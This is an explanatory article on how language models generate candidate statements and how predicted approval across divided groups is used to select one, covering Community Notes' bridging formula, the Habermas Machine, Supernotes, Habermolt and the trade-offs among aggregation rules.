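# Generating and selecting AI-written statements for predicted approval across divided groups

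## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Selecting AI-written statements for predicted approval is a way to produce a short text that people on both sides of a dispute can accept. A language model writes many versions of the text, a second model estimates how people with different views would rate each one, and a program keeps the version with the best estimates. Researchers have applied the method to fact-checking notes, which appear under misleading posts on social media, and to consensus statements, which are meant to express a position that most members of a divided group can endorse.

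The notes come from Community Notes, a programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short, sourced corrections to posts and rate one another's work. X shows a note to all its users only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Suppose that in the summer of 2024 a post claims that President Biden has wiped out Americans' medical debt, and three volunteers propose notes. The first writes that this is false and that the president's supporters are lying again. The second writes at length about what the administration is doing for families in debt and barely mentions that the claim is false. The third cites the Supreme Court's ruling against Biden's student-loan plan and comments on presidents who ignore the law. Raters on the right like the first and third notes and raters on the left like the second, so X shows none of them to all its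 users.

A language model with all three notes in front of it could write a fourth: Biden has not cancelled medical debt, though his administration has proposed keeping it off credit reports. That version has the correction one side wanted and the fact the other side missed, and the gibes are gone. Raters on both sides might accept it. But the model's first attempt could just as easily be clumsy, or lean one way without anybody intending it, and so it makes sense to write more than one and compare. In general terms the procedure runs like this:

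1. A language model writes a number of candidate statements, the texts from which the program will pick one. Together they make up the candidate pool.
2. An approval predictor, a model that estimates how a given person or group would rate a text, produces a set of predicted ratings for each candidate.
3. An aggregation rule, which can be a formula or a voting method, combines the predicted ratings into one score per candidate or directly into a winner.
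4. The program selects the winner and discards the rest.

The target is cross-group approval, meaning approval from people in groups that usually disagree, which is different from a high average rating. If 70 percent of raters lean one way, a note that they love and everyone else hates can have a higher average than a note that nearly everyone finds acceptable. The aggregation rule determines which of the two notes the search selects.

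### Writing many drafts and keeping one

A language model builds a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "President Biden has not", the token "cancelled" might get 50 percent, "forgiven" 20 percent, and thousands of others share the remainder. The program draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes the next set. Two runs on the same prompt (the instructions and material that the model receives) can therefore produce different texts, because once they draw different tokens, the later probabilities depend on that difference. Operators can also adjust the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. A high temperature gives more varied and more erratic drafts, and a temperature near zero gives almost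 the same text every time. An operator can get a hundred drafts by running the same prompt a hundred times, but many of them may be paraphrases of each other, which limits the choice.

Choosing between drafts that nobody has rated yet requires a way to score them. A reward model, trained on earlier human judgements, takes a text and returns a number that estimates how much people would like it. The usual reward model estimates the approval of one generic user, so it doesn't help with a divided group. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) therefore gave their model one participant's written opinion along with the question and the candidate statement, and the model estimated how strongly that participant would agree with the statement. For training data, each participant rated six statements on a seven-point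 scale. The researchers turned each participant's six ratings into fifteen pairs, dropped ties and people who had rated the same statement inconsistently when shown it again, and trained the model to predict which statement in each pair the person had preferred.

Running this model once for each member of a group gives the aggregation step what it needs, a row of estimates for each statement. But a model trained on pairs learns mostly the order in which a person ranks statements. Averaging its scores across people is therefore a weak spot, because it assumes that a point means the same thing for each person. Bakker and colleagues say they assumed this for simplicity.

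The simplest way to use such a score is best-of-N, which means generating N candidates and keeping the one with the highest predicted score. Bakker and colleagues used N = 16. Neither model changes, so an operator can swap the aggregation rule at the last moment without retraining anything. The returns shrink quickly. If the drafts' predicted scores follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, the best of sixteen about 1.8, and the best of sixty-four about 2.3. These gains are also only in *predicted* approval. Where the predictor has a systematic error, such as overrating vague wording, each extra draft is another chance to select a statement that benefits from the error. With enough drafts, this leads to overoptimization, where the predicted score keeps rising while real approval lags behind or falls. Selecting from sixteen candidates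 did improve real approval, as participants in the 2022 study clearly preferred the selected statements to those from a similar model without the ranking step.

In one example from that study, which the researchers picked at random from the statements on divisive questions, three participants had written about whether to lower speed limits. Two thought the limits were broadly fine, with some care needed in built-up areas or near schools. The third wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and road deaths. The model's statement said the current limits were appropriate, and proposed stricter enforcement near schools and teaching people how speeding affects fuel use and pollution. It gave the third participant's reasons a weaker role and left out the demand for lower limits. Only that participant can confirm a predictor's guess about whether they would still endorse the statement.

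### How Community Notes finds agreement between opponents

Community Notes faced the aggregation problem before AI writers arrived, with real ratings from volunteers. Raters mark a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and the software codes these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. In its early days, under the name Birdwatch, the programme simply required that 84 percent of a note's ratings be Helpful. A large or well-organized bloc can meet that bar on its own. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, which starts by predicting every rating from four parts:

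predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean measures how readily raters in general mark notes Helpful, and the rater intercept measures how lenient one rater is. The rater factor places the rater on the main line of disagreement, and the note factor places the note on the same line. The model multiplies the two factors, so the predicted rating goes up when they have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs. The note intercept is the part of a note's rating that leniency and viewpoint do not explain, and Community Notes uses it as the helpfulness score.

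The algorithm starts from a large, mostly empty table of who rated which note and how, with no data on how anyone votes. It adjusts all the model's numbers together until the predictions come close to the ratings. On X, the line it finds is roughly the political one. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe negative rater factors as left-leaning and positive ones as right-leaning. The developers kept to a single line because adding a second only reduced the prediction error on unseen ratings from 0.076 to 0.073.

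Besides the squared prediction errors, the algorithm minimizes a penalty on the size of the intercepts and factors, and most of the bridging effect comes from this penalty. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. The algorithm therefore penalizes an intercept five times as heavily as a factor of the same size, so it favors explaining a rating by viewpoint over explaining it by the note's general merit.

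In a hypothetical example, the overall mean is 0.4, all raters have average leniency (rater intercept 0), and every left-leaning rater has a factor of −1 and every right-leaning rater a factor of +1. Two notes each get ten ratings, nine of them Helpful, so both would have passed the old 84 percent rule.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
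| Note A | 9 Helpful | 1 Not Helpful | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Note B | 5 Helpful | 4 Helpful, 1 Not Helpful | −0.10 | 0.49 |

For note A, the prediction has to rise from 0.4 to 1 on the left and fall from 0.4 to 0 on the right. A note factor of −0.5 adds 0.5 on the left, since −1 × −0.5 = 0.5, and subtracts 0.5 on the right. The factor term thus accounts for most of the nine people's enthusiasm, leaving only 0.1 for the intercept. The fit is then almost perfect: 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the right.

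With note B the factor is of little use, because any value that raises the prediction on one side lowers it on the other, and both sides mostly said Helpful. The intercept has to rise instead. (The example holds the raters' numbers fixed to keep the arithmetic short. The real algorithm estimates them at the same time.)

If note A loses its only right-leaning rater, nine people on the left like the note and nobody on the right has rated it. The ratings no longer show whether the note is good or just appeals to the left, because any split of the missing 0.6 between intercept and factor would fit them equally well. The penalty therefore determines the split. Because it is five times lighter on factors, the intercept gets about 0.1 and the factor about 0.5, the same as before. With equal penalties, the intercept would have been 0.3. A note therefore needs approval from the other side, and a lack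 of objections is not enough.

Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold at an intercept of 0.40. A note at or above it becomes Currently Rated Helpful, or Helpful status for short, and everyone on X can see it. A note at −0.08 or below becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful, and anything in between stays at Needs More Ratings. Note B reaches Helpful status and note A does not. The 2022 software ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 percent of the time, along with people who had written poorly received notes, and then repeated the calculation. This removed about half of the raters, so the final score reflected agreement among people who already had some record of siding with the eventual consensus.

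Other conditions can hold back a good note. The penalty pulls every note intercept towards zero, and Li and Bakker point out that a note with few ratings has little evidence to counter that pull. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an R Street Institute think-tank study of data up to March 2026, describes a separate rule that can hold back polarized notes. A note can collect dozens of ratings, most of them positive, and still remain at Needs More Ratings because the support came mainly from one side.

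Wojcik and colleagues tested whether a high note intercept corresponds to approval among ordinary users by surveying Twitter users outside the programme, who had never rated notes. Notes selected by the new formula scored about three percentage points higher on perceived helpfulness among Democrats, and about ten points higher among Republicans, than notes selected by baseline methods such as the 84 percent rule. This is decent evidence that the formula moves selection in the intended direction. Approval was still uneven, with close to 80 percent of Democrats finding the selected notes helpful, compared with a little under half of Republicans.

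The formula requires ratings, and a newly generated text has none. The approval predictor therefore estimates how a simulated jury, a sample of real raters whose past ratings are on record, would rate the text. The program puts these estimates into the formula in place of real ratings to get a predicted note intercept, which a search can try to maximize. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed also using this predicted intercept to train AI note writers. Under their plan, both AI systems and people may write notes, but only humans rate them and so decide which notes X shows.

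These methods developed over about four years. Bakker and colleagues did their work at DeepMind in 2022 with Chinchilla, a language model of 70 billion parameters, and the Community Notes formula appeared in print the same year. The Habermas Machine, a successor to the DeepMind system for groups debating political questions, followed in 2024, as did Supernotes, which applied the search to Community Notes by merging several proposed notes into one. Both remained research systems that their makers tested on recruited participants. X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025, and the R Street Institute counted 93 AI-written notes that month and 8,109 in February 2026. By June 2026 a single AI system, the open-source Community Writer, was producing 52 percent of all notes that reached Helpful status, according to its developers' paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer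 Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Its search is short. It generates up to three candidates with each of two language models and keeps the best from each.

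## Two systems followed from opinions to chosen statement

To predict a person's approval, the Habermas Machine uses a paragraph that the person wrote on the question under discussion, while Supernotes uses the person's past ratings of fact-checking notes. Many of the other differences between the two systems follow from this one.

### A session with the Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, described the Habermas Machine and tested it on adults living in the UK. They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Participants met online in groups of about five and worked through three questions in roughly an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, a session runs like this:

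1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. It has to be between 10 and 200 words long, and the average was 65.
2. The writing model, a version of Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, receives the question and all the opinions and produces sixteen candidate statements.
3. The approval predictor, a much smaller Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters, takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and returns a score. It does this for every combination of person and candidate, so five people and sixteen candidates require eighty scores.
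4. The program sorts each person's sixteen scores into a predicted ranking and counts the rankings as ballots in a simulated election. One candidate wins.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners. The participants rate and rank these finalists themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The writing model receives the critiques along with the earlier material and writes new candidates, the predictor scores them using each person's opinion and critique, and the group votes again.
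7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. Usually they preferred the revised one.

The group normally votes on four finalists, according to *habermas machine*, an online explainer based on the paper's supplementary materials. An operator can change the number of candidates from which each finalist is chosen. The 2024 experiments used 16, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example.

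Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time by counting how many ballots rank one above the other. A candidate that beats every rival wins. If there is no such candidate, for example because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method rates each chain of victories by its weakest victory. It then picks the candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which adding near-identical candidates cannot change the outcome. Sixteen drafts from one model will often include close paraphrases, and under a "most first places wins" rule, five versions of a popular statement could split its support and lose to a less popular one.

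The writing model drafts sixteen candidates for each of the four finalists, so every vote involves 64 drafts and, for a group of five, 320 scores from the predictor. Each participant ranks only the four finalists. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers how much each person would like each statement, whereas some other AI tools ask people directly. The participants' vote can correct a wrong prediction about the finalists, but it can't recover a good candidate that lost a simulated election.

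One published session, retold in the explainer, was about compulsory voting. The statement that the group ranked highest in the first vote acknowledged some possible benefits of making people vote but mostly opposed it, and proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion. No participant had raised that last idea, so the predictor had to estimate how they would react to it from the opinions they had given.

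In that session the researchers had replaced three of the finalists with statements from reduced versions of the system, to see what each part contributed. The full system's statement won the first vote. After the critiques, the winner came from a version that had the trained writer but no simulated election, and the revised finalists differed only in small details. One session can't settle how much the election adds in general, but this one illustrates how selection can add very little when the drafts are nearly the same.

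### How DeepMind trained the writer and the predictor

Both models began as general language models trained only to continue text, and the researchers then trained them in rounds on data from real groups. Bakker and colleagues developed the method in 2022. Participants needed statements to rate before any trained model existed to write them, so the team began with an unmodified Chinchilla. Its prompt described the task as that of a citizens' jury, then gave the question and the opinions. Once the team had some ratings, they added three of the better results to the prompt as examples.

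They then trained the writing model on the statements that participants had given an average quality rating above 5 out of 7. There were 1,525 of these in the first round. They ignored the separate agreement ratings at this step because they wanted the model to keep producing statements with a variety of stances for the predictor to choose between.

The researchers trained the predictor on 6,639 pairs of statements in which the same person had rated one at least two points above the other. Leaving out one-point differences made training faster and the results better. In a second round, new participants rated statements from the newly trained models, which added 2,355 good statements and 3,795 pairs. This improved the predictor's accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the data was expensive, so the researchers stopped there.

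Two details of this procedure made the models more responsive to individual opinions. When generating statements for training, the program silently left out the opinions of up to two group members. Those members then rated the statements, which gave the predictor examples of how people react when a statement ignores their opinions. The program also shuffled the opinions before writing each draft, which made the drafts more varied and limited the effect of the opinions' order. The other settings were ordinary, with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.8, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 80 percent of the probability.

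The Habermas Machine kept the general plan and changed several parts of it.

| | 2022 system | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Writing model | 70 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Approval predictor | 70 billion parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
| Human data for the predictor | Agreement ratings from 1 to 7 | Rankings of statements |
| Rounds of training | 2 | 3 |
| People behind the training data | 1,524 | 2,473 |
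| Aggregation rule | Average predicted agreement | Schulze method |
| Critiques and revision | No | Yes |

The training data for the Habermas Machine came from 578 groups discussing 1,630 questions. In each round, new participants ranked four statements per question, and the researchers split every ranking into pairs. They fitted the predictor to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into choices:

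probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If A is one point ahead, it is 73 percent, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88 percent. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same person, so adding ten points to all of one person's scores would not change the probabilities. This makes it risky to average scores across people, as the 2022 system did. The election avoids the problem because it uses only each person's predicted ranking of the candidates.

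Collecting all this data takes a lot of work, so an operator today might prefer to prompt a strong general model without extra training. Tessler and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger and newer model than their predictor. In one version, they gave Gemini a person's opinion and asked it to rank the candidates. In another, they ranked the candidates by the probability Gemini assigned to their wording, a method the explainer's author calls strange. Both versions did better than chance but significantly worse than the 1.4-billion-parameter predictor. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the small model did better mainly because it had learned from human preferences on exactly this task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of the preference data than for what a prompted model could do today.

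### Supernotes, from proposed notes to a simulated jury

Volunteers propose Community Notes for posts on X, but on about nine in ten of these posts, no note gets enough support to be shown. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) proposed using these failed notes to write a better one.

The writing model is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, used without extra training. Its prompt contains the post and a selection of the proposed notes, with the descriptive tags raters gave them, such as "argumentative or biased language". The program only uses notes that describe the post as misleading and still have the status Needs More Ratings. The prompt also contains an instruction to write a single note that could replace all the existing ones and appeal to raters with diverse opinions, without adding facts and within 280 characters. The program generates 100 candidates per post at a temperature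 of 0.95 and a top-p of 0.8, and varies which notes it includes in the prompt and in what order, so that the candidates differ in content as well as wording.

The researchers chose the prompt much as they chose the notes. They tried several templates on a random set of posts and kept the one whose selected notes had the highest average predicted score and the fewest rule violations. Any bias in the approval predictor could therefore affect the result twice, through the choice of prompt and through the choice among the hundred candidates.

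The paper describes a real case similar to the invented one about medical debt. A post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of people if he was re-elected. One volunteer wrote that Biden had no authority to do so and cited the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans. Another wrote that Biden was "not going to do it". A third pointed out that his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The selected Supernote said that Biden could not cancel the debt on his own, citing the court ruling, and that his administration was working on the credit-report ban. It left out the prediction that he would break his promise.

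To predict ratings, De and colleagues trained a neural network that takes 1,026 numbers as input. The post and the note are each represented by 512 of these numbers, called an embedding, which a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The last two numbers are the rater factor and the rater intercept from the Community Notes algorithm, which represent the rater's viewpoint and leniency. The network passes its input through ten progressively smaller layers and returns the probabilities of Helpful, Somewhat Helpful and Not Helpful ratings.

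The training data consisted of 2.1 million public ratings of English-language notes from 2023 onwards. The researchers sorted them by date, trained on the earliest 80 percent, used the next 10 percent to adjust the settings, and tested on the most recent 10 percent. To keep later information out of the predictions, they computed each rater's two numbers only from ratings up to the end of the period in question. On the test data, the network reached an AUC of 0.85. AUC measures how well a model separates the categories, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

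For each candidate, the program then draws a simulated jury at random from everyone in the Community Notes data and predicts how each member would rate it. Every rater has the same chance of selection, even though someone with ten thousand past ratings is much more likely to come across a new note and rate it than someone with ten. De and colleagues mention that the program could instead favour people who are likely to rate the note, or use a more polarized jury for sensitive political posts.

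The researchers tested the simulated juries by having them score real notes from the most recent data. The note with the highest predicted score also had the highest real score for 76 percent of posts with two proposed notes, 73 percent of posts with three, and 49 percent of posts with more. The actual task is harder because a hundred candidates written from the same few notes differ from each other much less than notes by different volunteers do.

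### From predicted ratings to a note score

The network returns probabilities, but the Community Notes formula needs ratings. Filling in each juror's most likely rating inflates the scores. Suppose every juror has a 55 percent chance of rating a note Helpful, a 15 percent chance of Somewhat Helpful and a 30 percent chance of Not Helpful. Helpful is the most likely rating for each juror, so the simulated jury is unanimous. If the overall mean is 0.4 and the jurors are of average leniency, the note's intercept is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, far above the threshold of 0.40 for Helpful status. But the network's probabilities give an expected average rating of 0.55 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.625, and therefore an intercept of only 0.225.

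A much better note, with a 90 percent chance of a Helpful rating from every juror, would also get 0.6. The program then could not distinguish a note with lukewarm support from an excellent one, which is a serious fault in a system that has to choose among a hundred similar candidates.

De and colleagues instead draw each juror's rating at random in proportion to the predicted probabilities. In the example, about 55 of 100 jurors would answer Helpful, 15 Somewhat Helpful and 30 Not Helpful. This only works if the predicted probabilities match how often raters give each answer, and the researchers found no systematic over- or underconfidence. When they compared predicted scores with the real scores of existing notes, the average error was 0.16 with the most likely ratings and 0.09 with sampled ones. Sampling also removed the ceiling at 0.6. An error of 0.09 is still large next to the threshold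 of 0.40, and a note with a predicted score of 0.45 could easily fall below it in reality.

The program then calculates the note intercept and note factor that best fit the ratings, keeping the jurors' numbers fixed. It subtracts the overall mean and the juror's leniency from each rating, then uses least squares to fit a straight line to what remains, plotted against the jurors' rater factors. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at a rater factor of zero is the note intercept.

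The result can be quite different from an average. Take a jury of 70 left-leaning members with a factor of −1 and 30 right-leaning members with a factor of +1, all of average leniency, and an overall mean of 0.4:

| | Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Average of the whole jury | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Note D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.3 |

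For note C, the line runs from 0.6 on the left to −0.2 on the right, passing through 0.2 in the middle. For note D, it is flat at 0.3. Note C has the higher average because the left has more members, but note D has the higher intercept because both sides find it fairly helpful. The real algorithm needs a penalty for notes rated by only one side. This calculation doesn't, because a randomly drawn jury will almost always have members from both sides.

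Random draws add some noise. In the example with the 55 percent chance of Helpful, redrawing the ratings of 100 jurors would typically change the score by about 0.04. With a hundred candidates, the winner is likely to be one whose random draws raised its score. An operator could avoid this by giving each juror the average predicted rating, 0.625 in the example, instead of a random one. The expected score would be the same, because the intercept is a weighted sum of the ratings.

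The program also applies four filters, and a candidate that fails any of them is out, whatever its score:

- It may only contain working links that already appear in the proposed notes.
- Apart from links, it may not be longer than 280 characters.
- Its language must be neutral.
- It may not contain speculation or opinion.

The program checks links and length with simple rules. For tone and speculation, it asks GPT-4o-mini a yes-or-no question about the text. Bad links were the most common problem. The program rejected 8 percent of candidates for them, mostly because the model had cut off part of an address and occasionally because it had invented one. When the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the candidates, 22 percent were rejected for bad links. Fewer than 2 percent failed for being argumentative or unclear, but that figure is hard to interpret because the same model wrote and judged the texts.

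None of the filters checks whether a linked page supports the claim next to it, though De and colleagues list this as future work. If a volunteer misread a source, the error can pass into the Supernote and sound more neutral there. The remaining candidate with the highest note intercept becomes the Supernote. In a test with recruited participants, most preferred the Supernote to the best existing note.

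### A written opinion or a rating history

The Habermas Machine can include a newcomer at once, because its predictor works from a paragraph that the person writes. Nearly everyone in the experiments was new to the system, since the researchers recruited fresh participants for each round. The system can also handle new topics, because people write about whatever question is asked. Tessler and colleagues held 12 topics out of training and found that the system worked on these too, as Bakker and colleagues had found with their held-out topics in 2022.

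The disadvantage is that each person has to write something new for every question, and the predictor then has about 65 words from which to infer everything the person left out. Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that language models may be less accurate for people who are most comfortable in non-standard English or another language, and that people who struggle to put their views into words could lose influence over the outcome. They suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them, and asking follow-up questions where the predictions are uncertain. The critique round already helps somewhat, because it gives the predictor a second text from each person, this time about a specific statement.

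Once a rater has a factor and an intercept, Supernotes can predict that person's rating of any note on any post without showing them the note, so a large jury takes little extra work. Someone who has never rated a note has neither number and cannot be on the jury. De and colleagues faced this problem in their own experiment, where the participants came from outside Community Notes. They had each participant rate ten existing notes on US politics that had strongly divided raters, which was enough to place the participants on the main line of disagreement.

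A new topic is a bigger problem for this approach. The network uses the post's text, so it can learn that raters on the right are tougher on notes about one subject than about another. But it can't distinguish between two people who have the same two numbers. They get identical predictions on every subject, even if one is a nurse and the post is about hospitals. If a new controversy splits people along a different line, such as drivers against cyclists, the rater factor contains little or no information about who is on which side. A single paragraph written by each person would probably show which side they are on.

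A more recent system is designed to combine the advantages of both. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where every user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps a written memory of their views. The agent can then join discussions in the user's absence. It writes an opinion based on its memory, proposes a candidate statement if it finds an important position missing, and ranks all the candidates. The Schulze method picks the winner, as in the Habermas Machine. The program puts late candidates in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents move them. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

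A memory of this kind could let an agent predict a person's views on a new topic without asking them, but the opinions came out too similar. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within the same discussion on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Still, the most likely explanation is that the language model gave its own default opinion when the memory contained nothing relevant. Agents with longer memories did no better, and their opinions were, if anything, slightly more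 similar to everyone else's.

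## Choosing the score that the search will maximize

Different aggregation rules can pick different winners from the same predicted ratings. Imagine a town with two camps, one with 70 percent of the residents and one with 30 percent, and three candidate statements with these predicted approval rates:

| | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Mean approval | Lowest group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
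| Statement A | 0.98 | 0.40 | **0.806** | 0.40 | 0.392 |
| Statement B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.685 | **0.65** | 0.455 |
| Statement C | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.795 | 0.55 | **0.495** |

The last three columns come from three simple formulas:

mean approval = 0.7 × majority approval + 0.3 × minority approval

lowest group approval = the smaller of the two approval rates

product = majority approval × minority approval

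The mean selects A, which most of the minority rejects. It counts every resident equally, so the majority's eight extra points of approval for A outweigh the fifteen points the minority loses compared with C. The smaller a minority is, the less its objections can affect the result.

The lowest-group rule selects B. In a town of 1,000 people, 685 would approve of B and 795 of C, so choosing B loses 110 supporters but raises the minority's approval by ten points. The rule would still select B if the minority were only 3 percent of the town. This is strong protection for small groups, and some people will find it excessive.

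Maximizing the product selects C because it compares percentage changes. Moving from A to C lowers the majority's approval by about 8 percent and raises the minority's by more than a third. Moving from C to B lowers the majority's approval by 22 percent and raises the minority's by only 18 percent. A statement that one group rejects completely gets a product of zero, however much the other group likes it.

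### A dial between the average and the worst-off

Bakker and colleagues put these options on one scale with a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted approvals of the n people in the group, and α sets the aversion to inequality. At α = 0, the formula is the ordinary mean. At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the nth root of the product of all the approvals replaces it. As α grows, the result approaches the approval of the least satisfied person. If each town resident's predicted approval equals their camp's approval rate, A scores highest for α up to about 0.3, C between about 0.3 and 5.5, and B above that.

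Bakker and colleagues found no sign that the choice of formula makes the difference an operator might expect. They selected statements by the mean, the product and the minimum of the predicted ratings, had people rate them, and put the real ratings into all three formulas. No group of statements did best on the formula used to select it. The only difference that stood out from chance was that statements selected for the highest mean did better on the minimum than those selected for the highest minimum. The researchers suspect that selecting by the mean already raised the lowest ratings. Another possible reason is that sixteen drafts from one model rarely differ as much as A and B do, which leaves little to choose between.

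The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to prediction errors. Suppose the predictor overstates the minority's approval by 30 percent for every statement. The product rule still selects C, because the error multiplies all three products by 1.3. The lowest-group rule switches from B to C, because the lower of C's two predicted scores is now 0.715, while B's is 0.70. Like averaging, the lowest-group rule needs scores that are comparable across groups.

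### Ranked ballots and the note intercept

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, works only with rankings. If a 70% majority ranks three statements A, C, B and the other 30% rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival by 70 to 30 and wins. A would also win if the split were 51 to 49. The rankings don't show how strongly the minority objects to A, or how little the majority would lose by accepting C.

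Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, criticize the Schulze method for this reason. They accept that minority opinions influenced the Habermas Machine's winning statements on average, but want a guarantee that holds in every deliberation. They also object to the method's resistance to duplicates, which was DeepMind's reason for choosing it. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins, and the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one.

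The note intercept from Community Notes scores the three statements differently again. If the two camps have rater factors of −1 and +1, a statement's score depends on the midpoint between their approval rates, regardless of the camps' sizes. The midpoints are 0.69 for A, 0.675 for B and 0.725 for C, so C ranks first. A ranks ahead of B because a high approval rate in one camp can make up for a low one in the other.

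### Who decides what the groups are

Any rule that compares groups needs a person or an algorithm to define the groups. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes three existing approaches. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, looks for statements with high approval across demographic groups fixed in advance. Polis, an online discussion platform that Taiwan used in deciding how to regulate Uber, derives its groups from votes. Participants submit short opinions and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's, and the software clusters people with similar voting records. Community Notes uses its rater factors, which place raters along a continuous line instead of in separate groups.

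Polis calls its measure group-informed consensus. As Revel and Pénigaud describe it, a statement scores well if its estimated probability of approval is high both inside and outside any given group. One way to calculate such a score is to multiply the approval rates of all the clusters, as in the product column above.

With a product, the number of clusters can change which statement wins. If the software splits the town's majority into four clusters with identical views and leaves the minority as one, the majority's approval is multiplied in four times. A then gets 0.98⁴ × 0.40 = 0.369 and C gets 0.90⁴ × 0.55 = 0.361, so A wins even though no one's views have changed. The lowest-group rule avoids this problem because duplicating a group doesn't change the minimum.

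A learned line involves a similar choice of where to put zero. If the majority's rater factor were −0.5 instead of −1, zero would be closer to the majority, and A would beat C on the note intercept by 0.787 to 0.783, before the overall mean is subtracted. Revel and Pénigaud also report an observation by the researchers Max Nickel and Smitha Milli that the Community Notes calculation seems to push raters towards opposite ends of the line even when the ratings show no such division.

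Everyone can see and dispute fixed groups, but they protect only people the operator thought of. Suppose the town's minority consists of tenants (20 percent of the town) and farmers (10 percent). Tenants approve of statement B at 0.90 and farmers at 0.15, which averages out to the 0.65 in the table. Both groups approve of A at 0.40 and of C at 0.55. With two camps, the lowest-group rule selects B because the average hides the farmers' low approval, but with three groups, B's lowest approval is 0.15 and the rule selects C.

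When Bakker and colleagues left some people's opinions out of a statement, those people agreed with it less than the others did, by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Both groups rated the statements' quality about the same, so the excluded people probably agreed less because the statements didn't fit their views.

Even with well-defined groups, the lowest-group rule can select a statement that hardly anyone supports. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. Each party is united behind its own positions, but one Republican and one Democrat also agree with each other on a couple of other issues. A statement on those issues has 1 percent approval in each party, while a statement of either party's positions has 100 percent in one and zero in the other. The rule therefore ranks the first statement higher, although 198 of the 200 people don't support it. An operator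 can prevent this by also requiring a minimum level of approval.

### One statement out of everything a model could write

Another option is to protect any set of people who agree, without defining groups in advance. Chooi and colleagues do this with the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981 for elections with a fixed list of candidates. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and larger coalitions need a smaller share. A coalition of 30 percent of the people has to prefer more than 70 percent of the alternatives, while a coalition of 60 percent has to prefer more than 40 percent. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

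A language model can write practically endless alternatives, so Chooi and colleagues measure shares by how often the model would write each statement. A coalition blocks a statement if its members all prefer every text in some set S to that statement, and

probability that the model writes a text from S > 1 − (coalition's share of the people) + ε

Raising the tolerance ε makes a statement harder to block. A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which nobody can block it, and the best possible value is zero.

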